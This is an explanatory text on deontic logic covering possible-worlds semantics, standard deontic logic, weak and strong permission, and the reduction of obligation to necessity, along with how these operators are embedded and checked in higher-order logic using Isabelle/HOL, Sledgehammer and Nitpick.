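# Obligation, permission and prohibition in higher-order logic

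## Possible worlds, higher-order logic and proof assistants

Deontic logic is the study of what follows from statements that something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), you have borrowed a friend's car and are obligated to return it by noon. It follows that you are forbidden to keep it past noon and that you are obligated to return it. Both conclusions are obvious, but they depend on what "obligated" and "forbidden" mean, so the textbook rules for "and", "not" and "if" do not yield them. Deontic logicians try to supply the missing rules. They write Oφ for "φ is obligatory", Pφ for "φ is permitted" and Fφ for "φ is forbidden", where φ stands for any sentence.

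Islamic thinkers compared obligation with necessity at least as early as the tenth century. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally proposed the first symbolic system of deontic logic in 1926. In 1951 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the work that established deontic logic as a field, modelling it on the symbolic logic of necessity and possibility.

### Possible worlds and propositions

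Unlike negation, obligation is not a truth function, so the truth value of "it is obligatory that φ" does not depend only on the truth value of φ. Suppose you have a duty to return the car by noon, and you return it and also buy your friend dinner. "You return the car by noon" and "you buy your friend dinner" are then both true, so a truth function would have to give the same verdict on both, and dinner would be a duty merely because returning the car is one. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes an exercise designed to lead students into the same mistake with "knows" in place of "ought". In the students' first encoding, the computer proves that a character who knows one truth knows every truth.

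The standard repair brings in other ways things might have gone. A possible world is a complete way things could be, at which every sentence is either true or false. For the borrowed car, four worlds are enough to illustrate the idea. At w₁ you return the car by noon and buy dinner, at w₂ you return the car and buy no dinner, at w₃ you buy dinner but keep the car, and at w₄ you do neither. (A full description of a world would settle everything else too, down to the weather.)

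A proposition is then the set of worlds at which a sentence is true. The proposition that you return the car by noon, r, is {w₁, w₂}, and the proposition that you buy your friend dinner, d, is {w₁, w₃}. The logical connectives become operations on sets. "Not r" is {w₃, w₄}, the worlds outside r, and "r and d" is {w₁}, the only world in both. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second.

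To represent duty, we mark some worlds as acceptable from the standpoint of a given world, meaning that everything obligatory at the given world is done in them. Suppose the acceptable worlds are w₁ and w₂. You return the car in both, so returning it is obligatory. You buy dinner in only one of them, so buying dinner is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The sentences r and d have the same truth value at w₁, but only r is a duty there, because d is false at w₂. The world you are actually in may not be acceptable. For example, at w₄ you ought to return the car but do not.

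If a proposition is a set of worlds, two sentences true at exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, even if their wording differs. For example, "you return the car" and "you return the car, and it either rains or does not" express the same proposition, so no operator on propositions can make one a duty and not the other. Logicians who want finer distinctions have to use something richer than sets of worlds.

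### Types, functions and quantifiers

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal language that can express such definitions exactly. The version used here is Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, published in 1940. It is classical logic in which every expression belongs to a fixed category, called its type. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives truth values, ordinary objects of the "cabbages and kings variety", and possible worlds as examples of separate categories.

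The construction starts from a few base types. One, *bool*, contains only the truth values true and false. Church's other base type held individuals, but in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) reinterpret it as the type of possible worlds, which is what *i* means below. One can add other base types, such as *e* for people and things.

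All other types are function types. If α and β are types, then α ⇒ β is the type of functions that take something of type α and return something of type β. HOL's negation takes a truth value and returns a truth value, so its type is *bool* ⇒ *bool*. A function of two arguments takes the first and returns a function that takes the second, so "and" has the type *bool* ⇒ (*bool* ⇒ *bool*).

Types also block paradoxes that rely on applying a predicate to itself. A predicate of individuals has type *e* ⇒ *bool* and accepts only things of type *e*, so it cannot take itself as an argument, and the language cannot express the property of "not applying to itself".

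To name a function without inventing a symbol for it, one uses Church's λ (lambda). The expression λn. 4·n + 3 denotes the function that returns 4·n + 3 for any number n. Applying it to 5 means putting 5 in place of n:

(λn. 4·n + 3) 5 = 4·5 + 3 = 23.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006), which gives this example, treats sets and properties in the same way. The expression λx. x < 10 denotes a function from numbers to truth values. It returns true for 7 and false for 12, so it can represent either the set of numbers below ten or the property of being below ten.

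A proposition, as a set of worlds, is therefore a function of type *i* ⇒ *bool*. Applying r to w₁ gives true, and applying it to w₄ gives false. The negation of r is the function λw. ¬(r w), which returns true at exactly the worlds where r returns false. An obligation operator must take a proposition and return another, since "r is obligatory" may be true at some worlds and false at others. Its type is (*i* ⇒ *bool*) ⇒ (*i* ⇒ *bool*). Operators like this, which map functions to functions, are ordinary terms in HOL.

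First-order logic, the logic of most introductory courses, does not. Its variables range over individuals alone. One can write "every great general is charismatic" in it, but there is no direct way to write "Napoleon has all the properties that all great generals have", because "all the properties" calls for a variable over predicates. In HOL the sentence is

∀p (∀g (GreatGeneral g → p g) → p Napoleon),

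where g has type *e* and p has type *e* ⇒ *bool*. Any predicate may take the place of p, including one that a λ-expression builds on the spot, such as the property of being admired by one's own soldiers. Put GreatGeneral itself in the place of p and the condition becomes trivial, since all great generals are great generals. It follows that Napoleon is one. So this particular sentence turns out to be equivalent to a plain first-order one, though the argument for the equivalence needs the step of substituting a predicate for a variable. The principle of mathematical induction has no such substitute. It states that any property which belongs to 0, and which passes from each number to the next, belongs to every number. First-order arithmetic has to replace it with an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express, and the list is still weaker than the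 principle.

The extra expressive power can also shorten proofs. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto discuss an inference by the logician George Boolos whose conclusion follows from five axioms. Boolos showed that in first-order logic without intermediate lemmas, which is largely how automated provers work, the shortest proof has more steps than anyone could write down in this universe. A person has to supply one definition that quantifies over properties, but today's provers then work out the remaining lemmas and finish the proof in milliseconds.

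### Object logic and meta-logic

Defining Oφ in HOL involves two logics. The object logic is the one under study, here a deontic logic with its own formulas. The meta-logic, here HOL, is the one used to define what those formulas mean. In the same way, a grammar of Latin written in English uses English to describe Latin.

Some symbols occur at both levels and are distinguished by their types. HOL's ¬ maps truth values to truth values, while the ¬ of the deontic logic maps propositions to propositions. The deontic ¬φ is defined as λw. ¬(φ w), where the ¬ inside the definition is HOL's. The validity of a deontic formula φ is also stated in the meta-logic, in the simplest case as ∀w. φ w, "φ is true at every world". Since HOL can quantify over worlds, propositions and relations between worlds, one can use it to state and prove both theorems of the deontic logic and theorems about that logic,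 for instance that a certain principle holds whenever the acceptability relation has a certain property.

The terms "meta-logic" and "object logic" can mislead readers of Isabelle's documentation. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) point out in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that Isabelle has its own minimal meta-logic, Isabelle/Pure, and that HOL is one of several object logics built on it. In work on deontic logic, HOL is the meta-logic and Pure is left implicit. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto defend the choice of HOL on practical grounds, for its expressiveness and mature software. This choice does not commit anyone to the view that moral reasoning is fundamentally classical.

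### Isabelle/HOL, Sledgehammer and Nitpick

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions and claims in a formal language and building proofs that the computer checks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich first developed it. Isabelle/HOL is the version for higher-order logic. Isabelle accepts an inference as part of a proof only if it passes through a single component, the inference kernel.

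Writing proofs by hand at this level of detail is slow, and the tool Sledgehammer automates much of the work. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) describes how it works. Given a claim, Sledgehammer selects facts that look relevant, typically hundreds, from the available definitions and theorems. It translates the claim and these facts into the languages of several outside theorem provers and runs the provers in parallel. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer tries to shorten the list of facts the proof used. It then looks for a proof from those facts alone with Isabelle's internal methods, most often a small built-in prover called Metis, whose steps are checked by Isabelle's kernel. In one example, the outside prover E receives 512 facts and finds a proof that uses three. Sledgehammer reduces these to two, and Metis rebuilds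 the proof from them in 23 milliseconds.

Because Isabelle reconstructs the proof, nobody has to trust the outside provers, which are large and complicated programs. But the reconstruction can fail. For one geometry lemma, the outside prover cvc5 found a proof, but Metis timed out after one second. Metis succeeded in 50 milliseconds once Bartl and colleagues' extension supplied the terms to substitute for the variables.

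Nitpick, by contrast, searches for a situation in which the claim is false. *Picking Nits*, the tool's user guide (Blanchette 2025), gives the example of "P if and only if Q", for which Nitpick finds the counterexample of P true and Q false. For a claim about possible worlds, it tries models with one world, then two, and so on up to ten, unless the user sets another limit. The claim "whatever is obligatory is the case" fails in the four-world story above, because at w₄ there is a duty to return the car but the car is not returned. Such a model, in which the premises of an argument hold but its conclusion does not, is called a countermodel.

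A proof establishes that the conclusion is true in every model in which the axioms and definitions hold. A prover cannot settle whether the axioms are true or whether they render the English sentences fairly. A proof also does not guarantee that the axioms are consistent, and inconsistent axioms imply everything, including any moral conclusion. Users of Isabelle therefore run Nitpick on the axioms alone to look for a counterexample to the formula "False". Any such counterexample is a model in which all the axioms hold, so it shows that they are consistent.

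A countermodel shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises as formalised. The conclusion may still be true, and may follow once someone adds a premise that the original argument left unstated. The details of the countermodel often suggest which premise is missing. Provers for HOL work with Henkin models, a somewhat wider class than the intended models, so a countermodel could in theory be an unintended one. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, note that this has caused no trouble in practice, because the available model finders return finite models, which are always of the intended kind.

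A failed search establishes much less. No procedure can decide every formula of HOL, so Sledgehammer may miss a proof that exists. Nitpick is "fundamentally a finite model finder" (Blanchette and Nipkow, *Nitpick*) and approximates infinite collections by finite ones. In an example from Blanchette's guide, Nitpick finds no counterexample to the claim that an arbitrary property P belongs to the function "add one". The claim is not a theorem, since P could be a property that nothing has. But on a finite set of numbers, "add one" has no value for the largest, so Nitpick treats the whole claim as undetermined. Infinite models matter in deontic logic too. If worlds are ranked from worse to better, there may be an endless series of better worlds with no best one, and a search through finite models cannot find that case.

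Much of the work on deontic logic in Isabelle/HOL follows the LogiKEy method (Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology), which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre set out in a 2019 paper. It arranges a formalisation in four layers. The bottom layer is HOL, the meta-logic. The second is an object logic, such as a deontic logic, defined in HOL. The third is a domain theory written in the object logic, for example the rule that borrowers must return what they borrow at the agreed time. The top layer applies the theory to a particular case, with a specific car, a specific friend and noon today as the agreed time. If the application gives an absurd result, the fault may lie in the theory or in the deontic logic below it, and one can revise either without changing tools.

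## Obligation, permission and prohibition as one-place operators

The simplest deontic logics add one new operator to ordinary propositional logic. The operator is monadic, which means that it attaches to a single sentence, as "not" does. Most authors choose O and define everything else from it, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

- Pφ = ¬O¬φ. Something is permitted when its negation is not obligatory.
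- Fφ = O¬φ. Something is forbidden when its negation is obligatory.
- φ is omissible when ¬Oφ, so that there is no duty to bring it about.
- φ is optional when ¬Oφ ∧ ¬O¬φ, so that there is no duty either way.

If you ought to return a friend's car, then returning it is permitted and keeping it is forbidden. Buying your friend dinner is optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this scheme back to William of Ockham and describes it as quite explicit in Leibniz. In his 1951 paper *Deontic Logic*, von Wright started from permission (P) instead of obligation, and called an act "morally indifferent" if both it and its negation are permitted, like smoking in a smoking compartment. That label is misleading, because buying your friend dinner is optional but goes beyond what duty requires, so it is not a matter of indifference.

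### What the traditional scheme assumes

According to a classification with medieval roots, every proposition is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. "Optional" is defined as "neither obligatory nor forbidden", so every proposition belongs to at least one class, and no optional proposition is also obligatory or forbidden. But the definitions allow a proposition to be both obligatory and forbidden. Excluding this requires the further principle that obligations do not conflict, ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ).

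The deontic square is a diagram with "obligatory" and "forbidden" at its upper corners and "permitted" and "omissible" below them. It displays six relations, and rewriting each with O alone shows what it depends on. (The arrow in φ → ψ means "if φ then ψ", which is false only when φ is true and ψ false, and ↔ means "if and only if".)

| Relation in the square | Written with O alone | What it rests on |
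|---|---|---|
| Obligatory is the opposite of omissible | Oφ ↔ ¬¬Oφ | The definitions |
| Forbidden is the opposite of permitted | O¬φ ↔ ¬¬O¬φ | The definitions |
| Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden | ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ) | No conflicts |
| Everything is permitted or omissible | ¬(¬¬O¬φ ∧ ¬¬Oφ) | No conflicts |
| The obligatory is permitted | Oφ → ¬O¬φ | No conflicts |
| The forbidden is omissible | O¬φ → ¬Oφ | No conflicts |

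The last four formulas are equivalent by propositional logic, so the square and the threefold classification stand or fall with the same principle.

Either O or P should be able to serve as the primitive operator, so Oφ should be equivalent to ¬P¬φ. By the definition of P, this amounts to Oφ ↔ O¬¬φ. That formula is not provable in propositional logic, where Oφ and O¬¬φ are two unrelated sentences. The scheme therefore also needs a rule of replacement, called RE, by which Oφ and Oψ are provably equivalent whenever φ and ψ are. If propositions are sets of worlds, RE holds automatically, because provably equivalent sentences such as φ and ¬¬φ then express the same proposition.

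Von Wright defended the no-conflicts principle in 1951 by appealing to ordinary language, in which he thought we would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. Many philosophers disagree, as McNamara and Prakken note in their *Introduction*, because a genuine moral dilemma seems to consist of two conflicting obligations. Whether conflicts are possible may also depend on whether an O-sentence issues a norm or reports one. In an example from Hilpinen and McNamara's *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction* (2013), "The Florida Keys must be evacuated" can be an order by the county authorities or a report that such an order is in force. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that the no-conflicts principle holds for norms themselves but fails for reports about them. A legislature can enact two incompatible laws, and someone who reports both is telling the truth.

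### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) builds the no-conflicts principle into a larger system. Its axioms are all the tautologies of propositional logic together with

- K: O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ)
- D: Oφ → ¬O¬φ

and it has two rules. Modus ponens takes us from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. Necessitation takes us from a theorem φ to the theorem Oφ. D is the no-conflicts principle in another form, and by the definition of P it can also be written Oφ → Pφ.

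Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the best-studied system, and others are measured against it. The word "standard" is part of its name and doesn't imply that the system is generally accepted. Hilpinen and McNamara compare the name to "Holy Roman Empire", and think most researchers would say that at least one theorem of SDL is not a truth of logic.

Necessitation looks the strangest of these principles, since it makes "it rains or it does not rain" obligatory. It applies only to theorems, so it does not make a thing obligatory merely because it is true. Von Wright refused to accept such duties in 1951, on the ground that neither ordinary language nor any logical argument settles whether a tautology is obligatory. The refusal makes little difference in practice, because in his own system every tautology is obligatory if anything is. The disputed principle therefore excludes only codes under which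 nothing is obligatory and everything is permitted.

In SDL, necessitation and K together yield a frequently used rule, usually called RM: if φ entails ψ, then Oφ entails Oψ. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Suppose that φ → ψ is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, O(φ → ψ) is a theorem.
3. By K, so is O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ).
4. By modus ponens, so is Oφ → Oψ.

RM justifies the inference from "you are obligated to return the car by noon" to "you are obligated to return the car". Applying RM in both directions gives RE. Similar rules hold for permission and prohibition. If φ entails ψ, then Pφ entails Pψ, but for prohibition the direction reverses, so Fψ entails Fφ. If driving the car is forbidden, so is driving it slowly. Some instances of RM are less welcome, such as Oφ → O(φ ∨ ψ), where ∨ is "or". This leads to Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or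 burn it.

A logic that accommodates moral dilemmas must delete D and also weaken K or RM. Suppose that Oφ and O¬φ are both true. Since φ entails ¬φ → ψ for any ψ, RM gives O(¬φ → ψ), and K together with O¬φ then gives Oψ. A single conflict would therefore make everything obligatory.

### Acceptable worlds

A model for SDL consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation that links each world to the worlds acceptable from its standpoint, and a specification of which simple sentences are true at which worlds. The clause for obligation is the one already used for the borrowed car:

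Oφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world acceptable from w.

In HOL this becomes a short definition that quantifies over worlds. The truth conditions for the other operators follow from their definitions. Pφ is true at w if φ is true at some acceptable world, and Fφ is true at w if φ is true at none. An omissible proposition is false at some acceptable world, and an optional one is true at some acceptable worlds and false at others.

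The relation must be serial, meaning that every world has at least one acceptable world. This makes D valid. Suppose Oφ is true at w. By seriality, some world v is acceptable from w, and φ is true at v because it is true at all the worlds acceptable from w. If O¬φ were also true at w, then ¬φ would be true at v too, which is impossible, so ¬O¬φ is true at w. Without seriality, D can fail. If w had no acceptable worlds, every φ, even a contradiction, would trivially be true at all of them, so everything would be obligatory at w and nothing permitted. The formulas true at every world of every serial model are exactly the theorems of SDL.

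Hilpinen and McNamara describe a variant that accommodates von Wright's doubt about tautologies. It drops seriality and instead changes the clause for O, so that Oφ is true at w if there is at least one acceptable world and φ is true at all acceptable worlds. D still holds, by the same proof. But at a world with no acceptable worlds nothing is obligatory, not even a tautology, so necessitation fails. Adding the axiom that tautologies are obligatory restores SDL.

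The logic of necessity usually includes the principle that whatever is necessary is true, which is stronger than D. Its deontic counterpart, Oφ → φ, fails at w₄ in the borrowed-car story. Validating it would require a reflexive relation, so that every world is acceptable from its own standpoint, and then nobody could violate an obligation. Reflexivity would also validate φ → Pφ, the principle that whatever happens is permitted. But as von Wright observed in 1951, the fact that someone performs an act implies nothing about its deontic status.

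A more modest principle is O(Oφ → φ), roughly "it ought to be the case that whatever ought to be is". Many find it plausible, but it is not a theorem of SDL. For a countermodel, take three worlds, i, j and k. Only j is acceptable from i, only k is acceptable from j, and only k is acceptable from itself. Let φ be true at k and false at j. Then Oφ is true at j, so Oφ → φ is false there. Since j is the only world acceptable from i, O(Oφ → φ) is false at i. Validating the principle requires that every world acceptable from some world be acceptable from itself.

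### Weak and strong permission

In SDL, Pφ is by definition the same as ¬Fφ, so permission is just the absence of prohibition. Von Wright accepted this in 1951, but by 1963, in "The Analysis of Norms", a chapter of *Norm and Action*, he thought it a serious error. New kinds of act keep coming into existence, so no authority can have taken a position on all of them. An act is weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it, and strongly permitted if the authority's norms also cover it. Roughly, strong permission means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, though the permission may also follow from other norms it has issued. A child whose parents have never mentioned smoking may be weakly permitted to smoke, but cannot plausibly claim that the parents gave permission.

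Von Wright argued that the legal maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law", does not make "permitted" mean "not forbidden". Where the maxim concerns what people may do, and not merely what the courts may punish, it is itself a norm that permits everything the rest of the code does not forbid. A legal order may contain such a norm or lack it, so the norm cannot be part of the meaning of "permitted". The reverse maxim, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, would be unsafe to adopt, because if a code permitted neither an act nor its omission, the maxim would forbid both.

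In *Deontic Logics* (1967), von Wright located the disagreement in one half of an equivalence. He made the point for conditional permission, but it carries over to the one-place operator. The definition of P combines two claims:

- Pφ → ¬O¬φ: what is permitted is not forbidden.
- ¬O¬φ → Pφ: what is not forbidden is permitted.

He thought it contrary to the meaning of the words to call an act both permitted and forbidden, so whatever is permitted is not forbidden. He doubted that the converse, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, is a truth of logic. Someone who rejects the converse must treat O and P as separate primitives and give each its own axioms.

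In 1963 von Wright suggested that when an authority expressly permits an act, it declares that it tolerates the act. If the authority is only declaring that it intends not to interfere, he saw no norm in the declaration. If it is promising not to interfere, it has in effect forbidden itself to do so. Permission can then be defined in terms of prohibition, though the prohibition is on the authority rather than on the person permitted to act. He found this attractive but left the question open.

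In *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive*, Gustafsson (2020) objects that promises by an authority have little to do with moral permission. On many ethical theories, an act is permissible because it conforms to an impersonal principle, and nobody has permitted it. He is also not convinced by legal gaps due to new technology, since we normally treat what the legislator has not considered as legal. He prefers the example of a state of nature, where there is no law and so no act is legally required, forbidden or permitted.

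The moral parallel is error theory, the view that all claims of the form "this is obligatory", "this is forbidden" or "this is permissible" are false. Under SDL's definitions this view contradicts itself, because if "not φ-ing is obligatory" is false, then "φ-ing is permissible" is true. Gustafsson argues that error theory may be wrong but does not rest on a misunderstanding of the word "permissible". He also argues that no other definition of permission in terms of obligation and prohibition would solve the problem. The view that every act is permissible and none is obligatory or forbidden matches error theory on every obligation and prohibition but differs on every permission, so no such definition can distinguish the two views.

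Definitions in the other direction do better. Gustafsson proposes

- Oφ = Pφ ∧ ¬P¬φ
- Fφ = ¬Pφ ∧ P¬φ.

Error theory is consistent with both, but they exclude moral dilemmas by definition, as D does by axiom. Gustafsson and von Wright agree that a duty to do something is a prohibition on leaving it undone.

If "permissible" only denies a moral claim, an error theorist can agree that everything is permissible. Gustafsson objects that a view on which everything is permissible differs from one on which acts have no moral status at all. That seems right for one ordinary sense of "permissible". A defender of SDL can still stipulate that P means weak permission, but must then stop reading Pφ as "morality allows φ". Gustafsson also exempts logics that only model a moral standpoint someone has already adopted.

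Suppose we keep the clause that Pφ is true when φ is true at some acceptable world, but drop seriality and define O and F in Gustafsson's way. Then Oφ is true exactly when there is at least one acceptable world and φ is true at all such worlds, which is Hilpinen and McNamara's revised clause. At a world with no acceptable worlds, nothing is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, as in the state of nature. If we restore seriality, Gustafsson's definitions agree with SDL's everywhere, so this part of the dispute is about whether some standard is always in force.

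Von Wright's gaps are harder to represent, because they affect some acts and not others. If there is an acceptable world, either φ or ¬φ is true there, so at least one of them is permitted, even if no legislator has ever thought about φ. To distinguish "the code permits φ" from "the code does not mention φ", one has to represent the norms themselves as well as the worlds that comply with them. Input/output logics do this, and *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) analyses weak and strong permission across these systems.

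### Reducing obligation to necessity

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to do without a primitive deontic operator. Leibniz had anticipated them by defining the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. Write □φ for "φ is necessary" and ◇φ for "φ is possible", and let d be the sentence "all normative demands are met". (In the four-world story d stood for buying dinner, which has nothing to do with its use here.) Kanger's version of the definition is

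Oφ = □(d → φ).

Something is obligatory if it must be so whenever all demands are met. If d means that all demands are met, Oφ can be defined as □(d → φ). Pφ is then equivalent to ◇(d ∧ φ), which means that φ is compatible with meeting all demands, and Fφ is equivalent to □(φ → ¬d). Anderson instead used a constant s, for "a sanction is due" or "some demand has been violated", and defined Oφ as □(¬φ → s). The two definitions of Oφ are equivalent if s is ¬d.

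The logic of □ needs only its own versions of K and necessitation, plus one special axiom, ◇d, which means that it is possible to meet all demands. The principles of SDL are then provable. For D, suppose that Oφ and O¬φ both hold. Then d necessitates both φ and ¬φ, so d is impossible, contrary to the axiom. The acceptable worlds are the possible worlds at which d is true, and ◇d guarantees that there is at least one. For formulas whose only modal operator is O, the reduction yields exactly the theorems of SDL.

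Defining Oφ as □(d → φ), where d is the proposition that all demands are met, adds theorems that relate obligation to necessity and possibility. One is Oφ → ◇φ, a version of Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". It holds because d is possible and necessitates φ, so φ is possible. This is weaker than Kant's principle as usually understood, since a thing can be possible in itself but beyond the power of the person who is supposed to do it. Another theorem is □φ → Oφ, which makes every necessary truth obligatory. Od is also a theorem, so it is obligatory to meet all demands.

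The reduction becomes stronger than SDL if □ expresses necessity in the ordinary sense, so that whatever is necessary is true. Oφ then implies d → φ, so d implies Oφ → φ. Since this follows from the axioms alone, necessitation gives □(d → (Oφ → φ)), which is O(Oφ → φ), the principle that failed in the three-world countermodel. Leibniz, Kanger and Anderson all had ordinary necessity in mind, so SDL is too weak from their standpoint. Oφ → φ itself remains unprovable, since d may be false in the actual world.

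If d means that all obligations are fulfilled, the definition explains obligation in a circular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two other readings. The first reads d as "circumstances are ideal". But ideal circumstances may include acts beyond the call of duty, and if you buy dinner in every ideal world, the definition makes buying dinner a duty. The second follows Anderson's talk of sanctions. As Smiley summarises it in *Relative necessity*, a forbidden action is one "whose commission entails the application of the sanction". Taken literally, this is false of most wrongs, since wrongdoers often go unpunished. If the claim is only that the wrongdoer is liable to punishment, the explanation may be circular again, because "liable" may just mean that punishment is permissible. These objections apply to the reduction as an analysis of the concept of obligation and don't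 affect its mathematics, where d can be any sentence that is possibly true.

Logicians have also questioned the "must" in the definition. □(d → φ) holds whenever φ is a necessary truth, even if φ has no connection with anyone's demands. In 1967 Anderson therefore switched to relevant implication, which requires a connection between antecedent and consequent. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008) gives axioms for the resulting logic of obligation.

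In *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions*, von Wright used the reduction to define strong permission separately from weak permission. He replaced d with a constant I, whose content he left open, and read Oφ as "φ is a necessary condition of I". φ is weakly permitted if its negation is not a necessary condition of I, and strongly permitted if φ is a sufficient condition of I, that is, if □(φ → I). The theory adds only some clauses to exclude necessary and impossible propositions. Weak permission does not imply strong permission, because φ can be compatible with I without guaranteeing it. A strong permission to do φ or ψ also amounts to a permission to do each, which is how we normally understand an offer of a choice.

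But a sufficient condition of I guarantees everything necessary for I, so if you do something strongly permitted, you have fulfilled all your obligations. Buying your friend dinner does not guarantee that you return the car, so by this definition it is not strongly permitted. Von Wright answered that everyday permissions are elliptical, so "you may buy dinner" is short for "you may buy dinner and return the car".

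## Writing the one-place operators in higher-order logic

SDL takes about ten lines of HOL. Most of them define a symbol of the deontic logic as a function on worlds, and one axiom about acceptable worlds completes the system. Because each deontic formula simply is a HOL term, logicians call this a shallow embedding. (In a deep embedding, formulas are data of their own type and a separate function assigns them truth values.)

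### The definitions

An SDL formula is a proposition, so it has the type *i* ⇒ *bool*, abbreviated σ. A simple sentence such as r, "you return the car by noon", is a constant of type σ. HOL does not fix the worlds at which r is true unless someone adds that information.

The embedding "lifts" HOL's connectives from truth values to propositions. Implication follows the pattern already familiar from negation:

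¬φ = λw. ¬(φ w)

φ → ψ = λw. (φ w ⟶ ψ w)

The long arrow ⟶ is HOL's own "if … then" between truth values, and the short arrow → is the lifted one. The function φ → ψ returns false at the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false, and true everywhere else. The lifted ∧ and ∨ are defined the same way. The result of applying any of these lifted connectives at a world w depends only on the values of its arguments at w.

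O also looks at other worlds. It needs a constant R of type *i* ⇒ (*i* ⇒ *bool*) for the accessibility relation, where R w v means that v is acceptable from w. The definition is

Oφ = λw. ∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v).

Here λw binds the world at which we evaluate the obligation, and ∀v ranges over all worlds. Only the acceptable worlds affect the result, because the conditional is true whenever R w v is false. In the borrowed-car story, R w₄ v holds only when v is w₁ or w₂. Since r is true at both, Or is true at w₄. r is false at w₃ and w₄, but this doesn't matter because neither is acceptable.

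Permission and prohibition keep their definitions, Pφ = ¬O¬φ and Fφ = O¬φ. Pφ at w unfolds to ¬∀v. (R w v ⟶ ¬(φ v)), which is equivalent to ∃v. (R w v ∧ φ v).

The last definition is the validity operator, written with half-brackets:

⌊φ⌋ = ∀w. φ w

The operator ⌊·⌋ takes a formula of type σ and returns a truth value, so ⌊φ⌋ is a statement that Isabelle can try to prove. The bare formula φ is not, because it has a truth value only at a given world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a formula true in a model if it is true at every world of the model, and valid if it is true in every model. A proof of ⌊φ⌋ establishes validity, even though ⌊φ⌋ mentions only one collection of worlds and one relation, because HOL leaves the worlds, R and the simple sentences unspecified and the proof therefore holds for any choice of them.

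The one axiom is seriality, ∀w. ∃v. R w v, which means that from every world, some world is acceptable. Without it, the definitions give the weaker modal logic K, which has the axiom K but not D. An axiom can introduce a contradiction, whereas a definition in HOL cannot, because it only names something already expressible. Seriality does not introduce one, because it holds in a model with a single world that is acceptable from itself.

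### One proof and one countermodel

To prove axiom D in this setting, start from ⌊Oφ → Pφ⌋ and replace each symbol by its definition:

1. ⌊Oφ → Pφ⌋
2. ∀w. (Oφ → Pφ) w, by the definition of ⌊ ⌋
3. ∀w. ((Oφ) w ⟶ (Pφ) w), by the definition of →
4. ∀w. ((∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v)) ⟶ (Pφ) w), by the definition of O
5. ∀w. ((∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v)) ⟶ ¬∀v. (R w v ⟶ ¬(φ v))), by the definitions of P, O and ¬

The last line contains no deontic symbols, and the earlier argument for D proves it. By seriality, at least one world is acceptable from w. If φ and ¬φ were both true at every world acceptable from w, they would both be true at that one, which is impossible.

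Isabelle users do not have to write any of this out. The system unfolds the definitions, and Sledgehammer passes the result to provers that have no information about obligation. HOL as a whole is undecidable, but Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre point out that formulas of propositional modal logic unfold into its guarded fragment. In that fragment, each quantifier over worlds has a restriction such as R w v, and validity is decidable.

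For a formula that fails, consider Oφ → φ, "whatever is obligatory is the case". The borrowed-car story refutes it with four worlds, but two are enough. Let i₂ be the only world acceptable from i₁ and also the only one acceptable from itself, and let φ be true at i₂ and false at i₁. In the notation that Nitpick uses for its models, this looks as follows:

```
φ = (λx. _)(i₁ := False, i₂ := True)
R = (λx. _)(i₁ := (λx. _)(i₁ := False, i₂ := True),
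            i₂ := (λx. _)(i₁ := False, i₂ := True))
```

The expression (λx. _) followed by a list stands for the function with the listed values. The line for R therefore gives two functions, one for each starting world, and both return true only for i₂. The only acceptable world from i₁ is i₂, where φ is true, so Oφ is true at i₁ even though φ is false at i₁. The relation is serial, so this is a model of SDL.

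The two-world countermodel is the smallest possible. If there is only one world, seriality requires it to be acceptable from itself, and then everything obligatory is the case. Benzmüller, Claus and Sultana (2015) proved in *Systematic Verification of the Modal Logic Cube in Isabelle/HOL* that every serial relation on a single world is reflexive.

### K and necessitation without axioms

In a textbook presentation of SDL, K is an axiom and necessitation is a rule. In the embedding both follow from the definition of O, whatever R is. Unfolded, K states that for every world w,

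(∀v. (R w v ⟶ (φ v ⟶ ψ v))) ⟶ ((∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v)) ⟶ (∀v. (R w v ⟶ ψ v))).

Suppose the first two parts hold, and take any v acceptable from w. The first part gives φ v ⟶ ψ v and the second gives φ v, so ψ v follows without assuming seriality.

Necessitation, the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is Oφ, becomes an implication between two validity statements, ⌊φ⌋ ⟶ ⌊Oφ⌋. This holds because a formula true at all worlds is true at all acceptable ones. With the arrow inside the brackets, ⌊φ → Oφ⌋ means that φ is obligatory at every world where it is true. This fails, for example, when φ is true at i₁ and false at i₂, and i₂ is the only world acceptable from either.

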